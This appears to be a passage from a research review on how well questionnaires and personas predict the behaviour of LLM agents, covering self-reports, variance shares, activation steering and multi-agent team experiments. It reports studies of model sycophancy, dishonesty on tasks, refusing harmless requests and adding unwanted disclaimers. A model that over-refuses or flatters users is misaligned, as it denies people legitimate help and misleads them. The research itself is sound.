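The questionnaires may also predict behaviour poorly because psychologists wrote them for people. Models differ in ways that no human inventory covers, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers. Contreras wrote items about these behaviours and found five stable dimensions in the answers of 25 models: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The models also answered 20 ordinary user prompts, and 151 people rated a sample of the responses on the same dimensions.

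The average correlation between self-report and human rating was .09, with a 95% confidence interval from −.07 to .18. Noise in the ratings was too small to explain this, since a perfect self-report could still have reached .55 to .78. Guardedness was the clearest failure, because people rated it more reliably than any other dimension, yet their ratings correlated −.14 with self-reports. Llama 4 Maverick's self-reported guardedness was slightly below average, while raters put it almost two standard deviations above average. Verbosity had the highest correlation, at .40, but with only 25 models the confidence interval included zero. Self-reported verbosity also barely predicted the number of words a model wrote (.12).

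Contreras also had language models rate the responses. On responsiveness, self-reports correlated .53 with the language models' ratings but only .18 with people's. The difference was just significant in a single test, so it may not hold up. If it does, a researcher who validates questionnaires with an automated judge could find much stronger agreement than human raters would show.

### Asking about a specific behaviour

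Contreras's dimensions suit models better than the Big Five, but they are still broad. Broad traits predict single acts weakly in people too, as the personality coefficient showed, so researchers may have been holding models to a standard that people would also fail. Kocielnik and colleagues tested this possibility with the Theory of Planned Behavior, which the psychologist Icek Ajzen developed to predict particular acts.

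According to the theory, a person's intention to do something depends on their attitude to it, the social pressure they feel (the "subjective norm"), and how much control they think they have over it. The intention then leads to the act. Questionnaire items specify the act, its target, the context and the time. A Big Five item might be "I see myself as someone who is cautious", whereas the corresponding item here is about intending to flip cards carefully in this card game. In people, intentions measured this way correlate with behaviour at about .47.

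Kocielnik and colleagues gave 11 models both kinds of questionnaire and the four tasks that Han and colleagues had used. The behaviour-specific questionnaire had two versions for each task, each about a different policy. For sycophancy, one version asked about judging independently and the other about deferring when uncertain. The researchers ran each model with each version under 27 combinations of settings, giving 54 observations, and did not tell the model to be consistent. The behaviour score measured how well the model's choices matched the policy in the questionnaire.

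In the same-session condition, the model did the task in the same conversation as the questionnaire, with its answers still in context. In the separate-session condition, it did the task in a new conversation without the questionnaire or its answers. The table gives the average correlations between the behaviour-specific answers and behaviour. The last column gives the correlation between behaviour in the two conditions under matched settings.

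| Task | Same session | Separate sessions | Consistency of the behaviour itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | .67 | .53 | .45 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 | −.02 |
| Risk-taking | .22 | .12 | .41 |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 | .98 |

Kocielnik and colleagues call honesty, sycophancy and risk-taking volitional, meaning open to deliberate choice. The same-session average for these three was .40, within the human range. The best Big Five trait for each of the three reached only .06 or .07. Of 88 combinations of model, task and trait, three were significant, compared with about four expected by chance, and one of the three ran in the expected direction.

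Models differed widely around this average. Within a session, the correlation was .75 for Claude Haiku 4.5 but −.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is from the same developer. In separate sessions, only Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation, and the other nine models were around zero or below.

However, the comparison with people overstates how well the models' answers predict their behaviour. A human correlation of .47 means that, among people who answered the same questions, those with stronger intentions were more likely to act. For sycophancy, honesty and implicit bias, the models' results form two clusters, one for each version of the questionnaire, with no clear slope inside either, so the correlation mostly reflects the different effects of the two versions. Stronger intentions went with matching behaviour among runs that used the same version only in risk-taking,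 where the overall correlation was .22.

The two-version design also makes the comparison with the Big Five uneven. The behaviour-specific questionnaires created large differences that behaviour could follow, while the single Big Five questionnaire produced little variation beyond noise. Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge this asymmetry and defend it by saying that specificity is the advantage they wanted to test.

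### A shared cause or priming

Two mechanisms could make a model's behaviour agree with its answers. One is a common cause, a stable tendency from training that influences both what the model writes about itself and what it does. The other is priming, in which the questionnaire is still in the model's input when it starts the task and sways its choices. Moving the task to a new conversation removes the priming but leaves any common cause in place, so the separate-session column helps distinguish the two.

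For sycophancy, the questionnaire seems to prime the models' behaviour. Models almost never switched to the user's opinion after a questionnaire about independent judgement. They switched 43% of the time after one about deferring, and 55% of the time with no questionnaire. Three models went from almost never switching to nearly always switching when the questionnaire was removed. A safety tester who asked about independence and then tested for sycophancy in the same conversation would wrongly conclude that these models resist pressure, because the questionnaire itself had produced the resistance.

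The questions may affect the model's behaviour more than its answers do. Changing the policy moved sycophantic behaviour by 7.5 standard deviations but attitudes towards the policy by only 0.9. Replacing the model's answers with random numbers before the task would show how much the answers themselves affect what it does.

Even answering the Big Five questionnaire, which mentions neither cards nor opinions, changed what the models did. Afterwards they switched 17% of the time instead of 55%, and turned over 13.2 cards on average instead of 8.9. The scores did not predict the models' behaviour.

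For implicit bias, the answers and the behaviour seem to share a cause, because both the behaviour and its relation to the answers persisted when the session changed. The relation is inverse, however. Kocielnik and colleagues compare it to people who show more of a bias when they try to suppress it, and suggest that safety training changed what models say about fairness without removing the underlying associations.

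The negative correlation has a simpler explanation. If a model shows the same bias in every run, but agrees strongly with a policy of unbiased sorting and only weakly with a policy of fast, intuitive sorting, its behaviour will match the second policy better than the first. Agreement with a policy will then correlate negatively with how well behaviour matches it, even though the bias never changed. When Kocielnik and colleagues compared matched pairs of runs using the raw bias score, the correlation was +.16. It is safer to conclude that these models endorse fairness and are biased anyway than that stronger endorsement of fairness predicts more bias.

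The best remaining evidence that answers can be both stable and accurate is for honesty, but it comes mostly from a few models. In separate sessions, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 235B and Claude Haiku 4.5 had correlations of .86 or more, while seven of the others had correlations of .15 or less.

Kocielnik and colleagues repeated the experiment with the models playing 30 personas, such as a retired Saudi businessman. The personas made the models' answers more consistent from session to session, but did not restore the link between answers and behaviour in any of the nine models that had lost it. For honesty, the correlation fell from .53 to .38.

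### Whether the models or the traits are at fault

Questionnaire answers predict behaviour poorly partly because the traits they measure are broad, as the human results suggest. Personas make some trait scores repeatable, which gives those scores a better chance of predicting behaviour. With personas, openness scores correlated .61 across sessions. Within the same session, openness correlated .21 with risk-taking, which is roughly how well a broad trait predicts behaviour in people. Its correlations with honesty and implicit bias stayed near zero.

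But the breadth of the traits can't be the whole explanation. In people, broad traits predict behaviour better when it is averaged over many acts, yet Contreras averaged a median of 37 ratings per model and found little predictive power. Taubenfeld and colleagues matched each statement to its own scenarios, which removes most of the gap between a general trait and a particular choice. Kocielnik and colleagues used behaviour-specific items, which still failed to predict what most models did once the questionnaire was no longer in the context.

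Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide good evidence in *AgentHabit* that models do have dispositions to report. They ran 18 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, on 86 everyday tasks with a simulated user, and recorded 23 habits, such as when the agent asks questions and what it does when the user's requirements conflict. They then split the tasks in half, built a profile of each model from each half, and matched each profile from one half to the closest profile from the other. The two profiles belonged to the same model about 90% of the time. With only a tenth of the tasks, the rate was still 80%.

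Models have these habits but describe them poorly. Song and colleagues asked 14 of the models multiple-choice questions about the habits. The answer a model gave most often matched its most common behaviour for 50.9% of the habits, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Scores ranged from 34.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 69.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Haiku had been one of the two most consistent models in the experiments of Kocielnik and colleagues, so a model can do well on one set of questions and poorly on another. Even 50.9% may overstate models' self-knowledge, because models share many habits and one could get some answers right by describing a typical assistant.

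Direct instructions have uneven effects as well. When Song and colleagues told Gemma 4 31B to adopt its rarest behaviour for each habit, the average rate of those behaviours rose from 3.6% to 23.0%. Heavy use of decorative symbols rose from 16.5% to 98.4%, while citing sources throughout an answer rose only from 4.1% to 6.6%. A developer who writes "agreeable" into a persona gives a much vaguer instruction than any of these.

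### What this means for forecasting a group

All of these experiments tested one agent at a time, so any conclusion about groups is an inference. If the ten agents with a shared budget scored high on agreeableness, that would confirm that the persona had affected how they describe themselves, but it would be little help in predicting how much money they will take.

Groups probably make the problem worse. Agents in a group constantly see one another's opinions, and the sycophancy task measures whether an agent changes its answer after seeing an opposing opinion. This was the behaviour for which self-reports lost all their predictive value between sessions. It also varied greatly with the rest of the conversation, which keeps growing in a group.

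A more specific questionnaire could ask about the response function directly, for example how much an agent would withdraw if seven of the other nine had taken more than their share. But a developer would have to check the answers against behaviour by showing the agent seven greedy neighbours in fresh sessions and recording what it withdraws. Doing this for each number of greedy neighbours measures the response function itself, which makes the questionnaire unnecessary.

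A developer who uses a questionnaire anyway should give it to a separate copy of each agent. An agent that answers the questions and then joins the group will still have them in its memory, and may act differently than it would have without them.

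## How much of one agent's behaviour comes from its persona and how much from its situation

A developer who distrusts questionnaires can put many personas through many situations, record what each agent does, and calculate how much of the variance in behaviour comes from the persona and how much from the situation. Estimates of the persona's share range from under 4% to over 90%.

The low figure comes from *Measure what Matters* (Yost, Jain and colleagues, 2025), which used situational judgment tests, a format that employers use to select staff. Each item describes a problem at work and offers several reasonable responses. Psychologists wrote 20 scenarios for police officers, each with one response for each of the six traits in the HEXACO model, which resembles the Big Five but adds honesty–humility. A language model then generated 4,000 variants that differed in details such as urgency,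 danger and time of day. The personas were fictional officers, each with a demographic profile, a scene based on a police memoir and one of eight characters, such as the "Tough Cop". Scenario accounted for 38.9% of the variance in the responses and persona for 3.75%, leaving 57.3% unexplained.

The high figure comes from *Stable Personas*, by Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026). They told seven models to play someone with low, moderate or high levels of ADHD symptoms, or gave them no persona. In each of 3,473 conversations, the model described a working day in the first person and filled in a 12-item symptom scale that runs from 0 to 36. Without seeing the persona, three language models then rated the description on the observer's version of the scale. Persona accounted for 92.3% of the variance in the self-reports and 89.5% in the observers' ratings.

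### What a variance share depends on

Both results could be true of the same agent. Suppose its behaviour Y is the sum of a persona effect and a situation effect, with no noise:

Y = aP + bS.

If P and S vary independently, the persona's share of the variance is

a²σ_P² / (a²σ_P² + b²σ_S²),

where σ_P and σ_S are the standard deviations of the personas and situations that the experimenter chose. Set a and b to 1, so that a one-unit change in either has the same effect. If the personas have a spread of 2 and the situations a spread of 0.5, the persona's share is 4/4.25, or 94%. If the experimenter swaps the spreads, it is 0.25/4.25, or 6%. The agent is the same in both cases.

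Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues varied the persona from almost no symptoms to severe ones and gave every agent the same task, so differences in situation could not explain any of the variance. The personas also described the same symptoms that the scale measured. By contrast, Yost and colleagues made all their personas police officers but used scenarios that ranged from paperwork to emergencies.

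In *Stable Personas*, the share of variance that persona accounts for depends heavily on the choice of personas. The average self-reported score was 1.2 for the low persona, 18.5 for the moderate one, 29.0 for the high one and 14.7 without a persona. If the experiment had compared only the moderate persona with no persona, persona would have accounted for about 17% of the variance instead of 92%. A follow-up, *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026), adds a second situation, but one task is to reflect on a typical school day and the other on a typical workday, so the range of situations is still small.

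The percentages from the police scenarios also seem to depend on how Yost and colleagues numbered the responses. They coded the six traits from 0 to 5 in alphabetical order and appear to have treated these codes as quantities rather than as labels. The total variance in their breakdown is 2.40, and the codes would have a variance of about 2.37 given how often their personas chose each trait. On that scale, a change from the agreeable response (0) to the open one (5) counts 25 times as much as a change from the agreeable response to the conscientious one (1), so a different order would have given different percentages.

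A persona's share can also be high because little else varies. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) compares survey respondents, each described by a persona of 31 attributes, with models answering in their place. With the variance of the respondents' answers set to 1, Gemini's answers had a variance of .872 and GPT-5-mini's .615. The variance left unexplained by the persona was .255 for Gemini, .147 for GPT-5-mini and .808 for the respondents. The persona therefore accounted for a larger share of the variance in GPT-5-mini (about 76%, against 71%) but produced more variation in Gemini (about .62, against .47). To predict how far a persona will move an agent, a developer needs the amount of variation it produces rather than its share.

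Fixed thresholds for these shares can mislead for the same reason. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) cites a rule from human research that context dominates when stable differences between individuals account for less than 30% of the variance. With agents, an experimenter can raise this share above 30% by adding a few extreme personas. The shares that researchers report for base models and personas in simulated networks require equally careful interpretation.

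To forecast how ten agents with a shared budget will behave, a developer would want to know how much of the variation in behaviour comes from persona and how much from situation, measured across the personas and situations that the group will contain. If all ten agents have the same persona, none of the variation comes from persona.

### Changing the setting while the persona stays fixed

It is often more useful to know how much behaviour changes when the persona stays the same and the setting changes. Han and colleagues at the University of Southern California gave agents a high or low level of one Big Five trait and had each talk to a partner without a persona. In a negotiation, the agent was a buyer demanding a refund from a seller who wanted a bad review removed. In a group decision, the pair started with opposite rankings of five artworks to rescue from a fire and had to agree on a single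 ranking. The table shows how often the pairs agreed under six of the ten personas.

| Persona | Negotiation | Rescuing artworks |
|---|---|---|
| High agreeableness | 20% | 90% |
| Low agreeableness | 0% | 70% |
| High extraversion | 10% | 80% |
| Low extraversion | 20% | 40% |
| High neuroticism | 0% | 90% |
| Low neuroticism | 10% | 30% |

Averaged over all ten personas, the agreement rate was 7% in the negotiation and 65% in the rescue. Agreeableness raised the rate by 20 points in both situations, so adding a persona effect to a situation effect reproduces the four agreeableness results exactly. Persona accounts for about 8% of the variance among those four. Neuroticism lowered the rate by 10 points in the negotiation and raised it by 60 in the rescue, so no single number describes its effect. Every individual persona's rate is a multiple of 10%, which suggests about ten dialogues per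 condition. If so, a 10-point difference could come from a single dialogue, but a 60-point difference is harder to attribute to chance.

Agreement depends on both agents, so concessions are a better measure of one agent's behaviour. By the end of the negotiation, agreeable buyers had given up more than 40% of the refund they first demanded, while disagreeable buyers stayed below 10% for most of the dialogue. In the rescue, Han and colleagues measured concessions by adding up how many places each artwork had moved from the agent's original ranking. An agent that fully accepted its partner's ranking would score 12. Agreeable agents reached 6 or 7, while disagreeable ones stayed below 3.

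In *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, Nagao, Terao and colleagues (2026) varied the agent's personality prompt, role and speaking style. GPT-5.2 played someone making small talk, a salesperson in an electronics shop or a customer there. Its prompt asked for a high level of one Big Five trait or specified no trait, and asked for an emotional style, a rational style or no particular style. They generated 20 English dialogues for each of the 54 combinations, and Gemini 2.5 Flash rated how strongly the agent expressed each trait. The table gives the variance shares as omega-squared, which corrects for chance differences in limited samples. Each row compares the prompt for that trait with no trait prompt.

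| Expressed trait | Trait prompt | Role | Style | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 31% | 25% | 4% | 21% |
| Conscientiousness | 7% | 9% | 41% | 19% |
| Extraversion | 21% | 19% | 27% | 8% |
| Agreeableness | 12% | 7% | 40% | 8% |
| Neuroticism | 68% | 8% | 5% | 12% |

For agreeableness, asking the agent to speak emotionally or rationally made more difference than asking it to be agreeable. Nagao and colleagues count this speaking style as part of the situation. If they counted it as part of the persona, the persona would matter far more than the situation.

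In the same experiment, the share of variance that a trait prompt explained depended on which other factors varied. In small talk, when only the trait prompt and the style varied, the openness prompt accounted for 73% of the variance in expressed openness. When the role varied instead of the style, the same prompt accounted for 25%. Agents with different trait prompts came across much alike in the salesperson role unless the prompt specified neuroticism, which makes the role a fairly strong situation in Mischel's sense.

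These are a language model's ratings of how an agent comes across, not measures of its choices. When a second model rated the dialogues, its ratings correlated with the first model's at .90 for neuroticism but only .50 for agreeableness, so the agreeableness figures are less reliable.

*PTCBENCH* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) varied the character's circumstances. Models filled in a Big Five questionnaire before and after reading that they were in one of six places, such as a bar or a workplace, or had experienced one of six life events, such as marriage or the loss of a job. Reading that it had divorced raised GPT-4o-mini's neuroticism score by 11.6 points, on a scale with a maximum of 60, and lowered its extraversion score by 10.3. The size of the changes also depended on the software around the model. In several places, GPT-4o-mini's conscientiousness score fell by nearly 20 points when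 it ran in AutoGen, a framework for building agents, but by only about 4 to 6 in CAMEL, another such framework.

Yu and colleagues also gave GPT-4o-mini preset personalities. A divorce raised neuroticism by up to 6.2 points in characters with a low preset and lowered it by 2.7 in those with a high one. They take this as evidence that the preset shapes how an agent reacts, but the limits of the scale may explain the difference. The high-neuroticism characters started at about 55 out of 60 and the low ones at 13.5, close to the bottom, so both had far more room to move toward the middle than away from it. The gap between the presets was more than 40 points, much larger than either change after the divorce. All of these scores come from questionnaire answers rather than behaviour.

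In *The Story Shapes the Agent*, the task's narrative affected behaviour far more than the persona did. Agents tended to follow the stereotypes of the subject, talking more in medical stories, reading more documents in IT stories and testing more in crime stories. However, personas that named a concrete action, such as a preference for conversation, kept their effect across settings because talking was an available action in every story. By that reasoning, a developer whose agents share a budget should write "withdraw no more than a tenth of the pot" in the persona rather than "be agreeable".

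### Inconsistency and if-then patterns

An agent that gives way in one setting and refuses to in another may be unreliable, or it may be following a stable pattern. To tell these apart, a researcher can break its behaviour down as

Y = μ + P + S + PS + e.

Here μ is the overall average, P is the persona's usual departure from it, and S is the situation's. PS, the if-then pattern, is whatever this persona does in this situation beyond the sum of P and S. Inconsistency, e, is the variation between repeated runs of the same persona in the same situation. *Personas Are Not People* (2026) describes people with a similar equation, which includes a term for how a particular person responds to a particular context.

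Separating the persona-situation interaction (PS) from noise (e) requires running each combination several times. Yost and colleagues collected five responses for each persona and scenario but kept only the most common one, so their unexplained 57% mixes the two. They argue that it can't all be noise, because there was a tie for most common response in only 5.3% of cases. This is weak evidence, since an agent that chose at random between two equally likely responses would never produce a tie in five runs. They are probably right that some of the 57% consists of if-then patterns, which would mean that personas matter more than the 3.75% figure suggests. Comparing the five responses for each combination would show how much of the 57% is due to these patterns.

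They also found that trait scores were stable from run to run, with reliabilities of about .87 or higher. But those scores average over many scenarios, so single responses could still be erratic, as they were in Epstein's diaries.

Han and colleagues interpret the differences between their settings as orderly adaptation, in line with whole trait theory, because the changes make sense. For example, cooperative tasks brought out differences in extraversion and agreeableness. Their interpretation is plausible, but a pattern can make sense after the fact without recurring. A stricter test would compare each persona's profiles from two halves of the dialogues, as Mischel and Shoda did with the children at the summer camp.

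### Trait representations inside the model

Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, and change them to see the effect. Zhang and colleagues looked for internal signals of the Big Five personality traits in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once.

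For each trait, the researchers generated 500 pairs of reactions, each pair containing a high-trait and a low-trait response to the same situation. They then searched for features that were active much more often in one kind of reaction than in the other. The conscientiousness feature was active in 347 of the high-trait reactions and 31 of the low-trait ones. After thorough rewording the counts were 349 and 20, so this feature doesn't depend on particular words. The neuroticism feature depended more on wording, and the difference between its high-trait and low-trait counts fell from 274 to 151.

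Next, Zhang and colleagues turned each feature up or down while the model advised users in a separate set of situations. The table shows how often the model gave the high-trait advice.

| Trait | Feature turned down | No intervention | Feature turned up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 63% | 71% | 78% |
| Conscientiousness | 83% | 87% | 90% |
| Extraversion | 40% | 45% | 66% |
| Neuroticism | 10% | 21% | 44% |
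| Openness | 52% | 52% | 54% |

The question was the same each time, so the intervention must have caused the changes. But the intervention barely changed openness, whereas ordinary persona prompts raised it from 40% to 62%, so those prompts must work at least partly through something other than this feature. The percentages are also averages over many situations. The same average could come from a feature that raised extraverted advice a little in every situation or from one that raised it greatly but only at parties.

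To look for differences between situations, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Personas*, had two 8-billion-parameter models answer questions on 30 topics under opposite personas, such as introvert and extravert. For each topic, they identified the neurons (single units of the network) whose chance of being active differed by more than 10 percentage points between the two personas. The patterns of these neurons varied greatly with the topic. Within one trait, the largest distances between topics were comparable to the distances between traits, and similar topics had similar patterns.

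Some of this variation may come from the questions' subject matter. The distances depend on how active the neurons were overall, as well as how much the persona changed them, and questions about sport and finance would activate different neurons under any persona. Wei and colleagues also plotted the answers by topic and found distinct clusters, but they used a method designed to find the view that best separates the labelled topics.

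Wei and colleagues' steering experiment is a better test of whether the situation matters. An earlier method boosts one set of neurons for each trait. They instead boosted neurons according to how closely the current question resembled each of the 30 topics. On two benchmarks scored out of 10, this raised the average trait score from 9.43 to 9.59 and from 9.09 to 9.26. On the first benchmark, the earlier method still did better for agreeableness and conscientiousness. Taking the situation into account therefore helped only slightly, although scores so close to the maximum left little room for a larger gain.

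Internal evidence of this kind can show that a model contains a trait-like signal and that changing the signal changes its choices. But the size of the effect depends on how strongly the experimenter changes the signal, just as the share of variance attributed to persona depends on which personas are chosen, so we can't use it to measure how much of an agent's ordinary behaviour comes from its persona. Both studies also used models far smaller than today's leading ones.

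### Persona as a prior, context as evidence

Persona and context both matter, so a forecaster needs to know which will have more influence when they conflict. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer an equation for a closely related problem. They asked Llama 3.1 8B whether various statements were something it would say, and measured the probability of "yes" and "no". Before each question, they placed up to 128 others with answers that fitted a target persona, such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist. They also steered the model by adding a direction associated with that persona to its activations.

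Their explanation is Bayesian. The model starts with some degree of belief that the persona applies, called the prior, and each example is evidence that raises it. Let o be the odds that the next answer fits the persona, meaning the probability that it does divided by the probability that it doesn't. Then

log o = a·m + b + γN^(1−α).

The constant b is the log odds at the start, with no examples and no steering. Steering with strength m shifts that starting point by a·m, whatever the text contains. N is the number of examples, γ sets how much they count, and α, between 0 and 1, makes later examples add less than earlier ones. Log odds of zero correspond to a probability of 50%, so the persona takes over when N reaches

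N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α)).

With invented values of b = −6, γ = 1 and α = .5, and no steering, the takeover comes at 36 examples:

| Examples | Log odds | Probability of an answer that fits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.2% |
| 9 | −3 | 5% |
| 16 | −2 | 12% |
| 36 | 0 | 50% |
| 64 | 2 | 88% |
| 100 | 4 | 98% |

Behaviour changes very little over the first examples and then changes quickly. Steering that subtracts 2 from the log odds delays the point where the new behaviour takes over to 64 examples, and steering that adds 2 brings it forward to 16.

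Across five personas, the equation's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting correlated .98 on average with the model's behaviour. The equation can therefore estimate behaviour between measured strengths, but its constants must be fitted again for each new persona. It describes averages over many questions and doesn't predict single answers. It stops fitting when the steering is very strong, and in one other model, phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect.

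Bigelow and colleagues did not test a persona prompt against contrary examples, and their theory would count a written persona as evidence because it is text. A natural extension is to treat the persona as the agent's starting point and the conversation as the evidence. If this extension holds, a persona that favours sharing gives the agent a fixed initial tendency to share, while evidence for selfish behaviour can keep accumulating. A stronger persona would delay the change to selfish behaviour without preventing it. The persona would then explain a large share of the variance in experiments with short conversations, but a small share in experiments with long conversations that contradict it.

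The extension would also produce what look like if-then patterns through simple addition. Suppose a persona always adds 2 to the log odds of sharing. If the context sets the log odds at −6, the persona raises the probability of sharing from 0.2% to 2%, and if the context sets them at −1, the probability rises from 27% to 73%. The persona seems to matter little in the first situation and a lot in the second, although it adds the same amount in both. The ANIMASK simulations used the same arithmetic by multiplying the odds, which is equivalent to adding to their logarithm.

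One result from Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues is hard to reconcile with this account. They also ran 18-turn conversations in which they told the partner to stay neutral. Observers' ratings of the high-symptom personas fell by 3.5 points between turns 6 and 18, but the agents' own questionnaire scores changed by only 0.2. If a single belief in the persona had weakened during the conversation, both measures should have fallen.

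In the experiments of Bigelow and colleagues, the examples were presented as the model's own earlier answers, but in a group, much of the context comes from other agents. If nine agents overdraw a shared budget, the tenth may not infer that it is greedy too, and it might even withdraw less to protect what remains. A developer would have to estimate γ for rounds in which only the others overdraw, and γ could be zero or negative.

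## Experiments on small teams of agents

Tests of single agents cover only the first inference, from a persona to what one agent does. To study the second, researchers run teams, vary the members' personas or circumstances, and measure what the team produces. In *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?*, Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026) gave the same disagreeable persona to teams doing three kinds of work.

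They started from person-environment fit, the idea in organisational psychology that a trait helps when it suits the demands of a task and hurts when it conflicts with them. Agreeableness should therefore help a team that has to cooperate and hurt a negotiator who has to bargain hard. They also cite meta-analyses of human teams in which the agreeableness of the least agreeable member predicted the team's performance.

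### One persona in three kinds of work

The persona was a list of seven adjectives from a standard set of personality markers. Every agent's instructions began by describing it as "very unkind, very uncooperative, very selfish" and so on. In the coding task, three agents wrote a small game together in up to five rounds. In the research task, five agents developed a research idea through discussion. In the bargaining task, a buyer and a seller negotiated the price of a product. A language model counted the milestones that coding and research teams reached, and a bargaining pair succeeded if it agreed on a price.

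To measure how the agents talked to each other, another language model labelled the parts of each message as questions, disagreements, suggestions or acknowledgements, meaning that the agent accepted another's contribution. With Q, D, S and A as the counts, the measure is

φ = (Q + D + S) / (Q + D + S + A).

A team that asks two questions and makes three suggestions for every five acknowledgements has a φ of .5. When φ is near 1, the agents keep proposing and objecting but rarely accept anything.

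In the coding teams, the persona raised φ to between .93 and .95 for all four models. Without it, φ was .44 for GPT-4o and Grok-3, .68 for DeepSeek V3.1 and .77 for Claude Sonnet 4. For GPT-4o, Grok and Claude, disagreements rose from at most 2% of the labelled acts to about half. DeepSeek's disagreements rose only from 3% to 10%, and it mostly replaced acknowledgements with further suggestions.

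The table gives the average number of milestones. The "neutral" persona described a similar character in politer words.

| Model | Coding: no persona | Disagreeable | Neutral | Research: no persona | Disagreeable | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11.1 | 9.5 | 10.6 | 10.5 | 3.5 | 8.9 |
| Grok-3 | 14.2 | 10.9 | 11.9 | 17.0 | 11.8 | 12.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.1 | 8.8 | 8.2 | 9.8 | 5.8 | 6.1 |
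| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.1 | 12.4 | 10.0 | 10.5 | 10.8 | 12.8 |

In research tasks, GPT-4o reached 66% fewer milestones with the disagreeable persona, DeepSeek 40% fewer and Grok 30% fewer. In coding, only Grok's drop was statistically significant. Keluskar and colleagues attribute the difference between the tasks to the form of the output. A program has to obey the rules of its language and meet a specification, which limits the effect of a rude discussion in a way that nothing does for a research idea.

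The buffering is clear only for GPT-4o. Grok lost 23% of its milestones in coding, not much less than the 30% it lost in research, and DeepSeek lost 27% in coding. (Another table in the paper lists a lower coding baseline of 10.7 for DeepSeek, which makes the loss 18%.) The coding experiment was also too imprecise to rule out large effects. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-4o in coding extends to a fall of 1.46 standard deviations, slightly more than its fall of 1.41 in research. Keluskar and colleagues add that code quality did not drop significantly, but GPT-4o's code could not drop because it scored 1.0 without a persona, the lowest score on a scale from 1 to 5.

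Some coding experiments report effects of personality. In *Agents with Feelings?*, Ding, Zimmermann and Ahmed (2026) gave each team of a planner, a programmer and a reviewer one of 54 shared profiles. Each profile combined levels of conscientiousness, openness and extraversion with an emotion such as fear, but left out agreeableness. Teams with the best profile solved 7.1 to 11.3 percentage points more problems than teams with the worst, depending on the model. But chance alone could produce a gap of about this size. If the profiles had no effect and each result had an independent standard error of 2 points, the best and worst of 54 results would differ by about 9 points on average. Fearful and highly conscientious teams also revised their work more and used more text, but did not consistently perform better.

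### Who is disagreeable, and when they speak

Hostility doesn't explain the damage in research. Claude's agents were the most hostile, with hostile language in 43% of coding segments, up from 12%. One called a teammate an "incompetent fool". Yet Claude's milestones held up in both coding and research. GPT-4o's agents used no hostile language in coding, but its research teams suffered most. Keluskar and colleagues take Claude's results as evidence that a trait's effects depend on the model. This seems right, but they don't identify why Claude's milestones held up.

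They also ran a pilot in which only one member of the team was disagreeable. If a team's average personality determined its results, one such member should do less harm than a whole team of them. This held for GPT-4o's research teams, which reached 9.7, 4.2 or 7.6 milestones when the disagreeable agent was first, second or third in order, compared with 3.5 when every agent was disagreeable. But with Grok in coding, a disagreeable agent in second place brought the team down to 7.1 milestones, well below the 10.9 reached when every agent was disagreeable. DeepSeek's coding teams fell to 5.3 in the same arrangement.

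If these results hold up, they count against two simple ways of predicting a team's behaviour from its members. Averaging the members fails because a team with two ordinary members did worse than a team with none. Using the least agreeable member, which is the better predictor for human teams, fails because the order of the agents mattered even though the minimum was the same in every case. The results also count against buffering, since the output was a program in both of the worst cases. A pilot with such uneven results can't support much more than that, and Keluskar and colleagues' advice to put a critical agent in the lead needs a larger experiment.

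### Bargaining and the word "uncooperative"

The persona had its largest effect in bargaining. The table shows how often the pairs reached a deal.

| Model | No persona | Agreeable | Disagreeable | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 71% | 1% | 16% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18% | 26% | 0% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31% | 60% | 0% | 10% |

Claude's agents, which had kept working despite their insults, made no deals. This doesn't test whether disagreeableness suits a negotiator, because both sides had the same persona and the experiment measured only whether they reached a deal. Person-environment fit predicts that a disagreeable seller gets a better price from an ordinary buyer. A developer could test this prediction by giving only one side the disagreeable persona.

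An agent told that it is "very uncooperative" may refuse a deal because it takes the word as an order. Keluskar and colleagues therefore ran a control in which they told agents to keep making proposals but never to accept one. With GPT-4o, disagreeable agents moved away from their opening offer in 90% of runs, agents without a persona in 95%, and control agents in 63%. With Claude, disagreeable agents moved in 36% of runs and control agents never did. So the persona doesn't have the same effect as an order never to accept. But the agents could still be treating "uncooperative" and "selfish" as vaguer instructions, and haggling without closing a deal is a reasonable way to follow them.

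The neutral persona tests this more directly, describing the agents as "direct, candid, independent-minded, skeptical of consensus" and more interested in efficiency than diplomacy. All the models had almost the same φ under the harsh adjectives. Under the neutral ones, coding φ was .44 for Grok, .52 for GPT-4o and .89 for DeepSeek, and hardly any agents disagreed. Most of the damage to GPT-4o's research also disappeared. Keluskar and colleagues conclude that the loaded adjectives amplified the effects, and that a smaller effect of the trait remains, which differs between models.

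Much of the original result therefore seems to come from the agents following the adjectives in their personas. The size of the remaining effect is uncertain, because the neutral persona changed the content of the description as well as its tone. Someone can be candid and sceptical without being selfish or distrustful. A better control would describe the same conduct in favourable and unfavourable terms, such as "thrifty" and "stingy".

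Trait activation explains little here. If the coding task gave the agents no occasion to be disagreeable, they should have behaved normally, but they argued as much as the research agents did. The task instead changed how much the arguing harmed the team's work. That doesn't explain why Grok's coding teams lost 16% of their milestones with the neutral persona, since by this measure they communicated the same way as with no persona. Either that loss is noise or the persona affected the work in some way that φ doesn't capture.

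### Teams that rarely disagree

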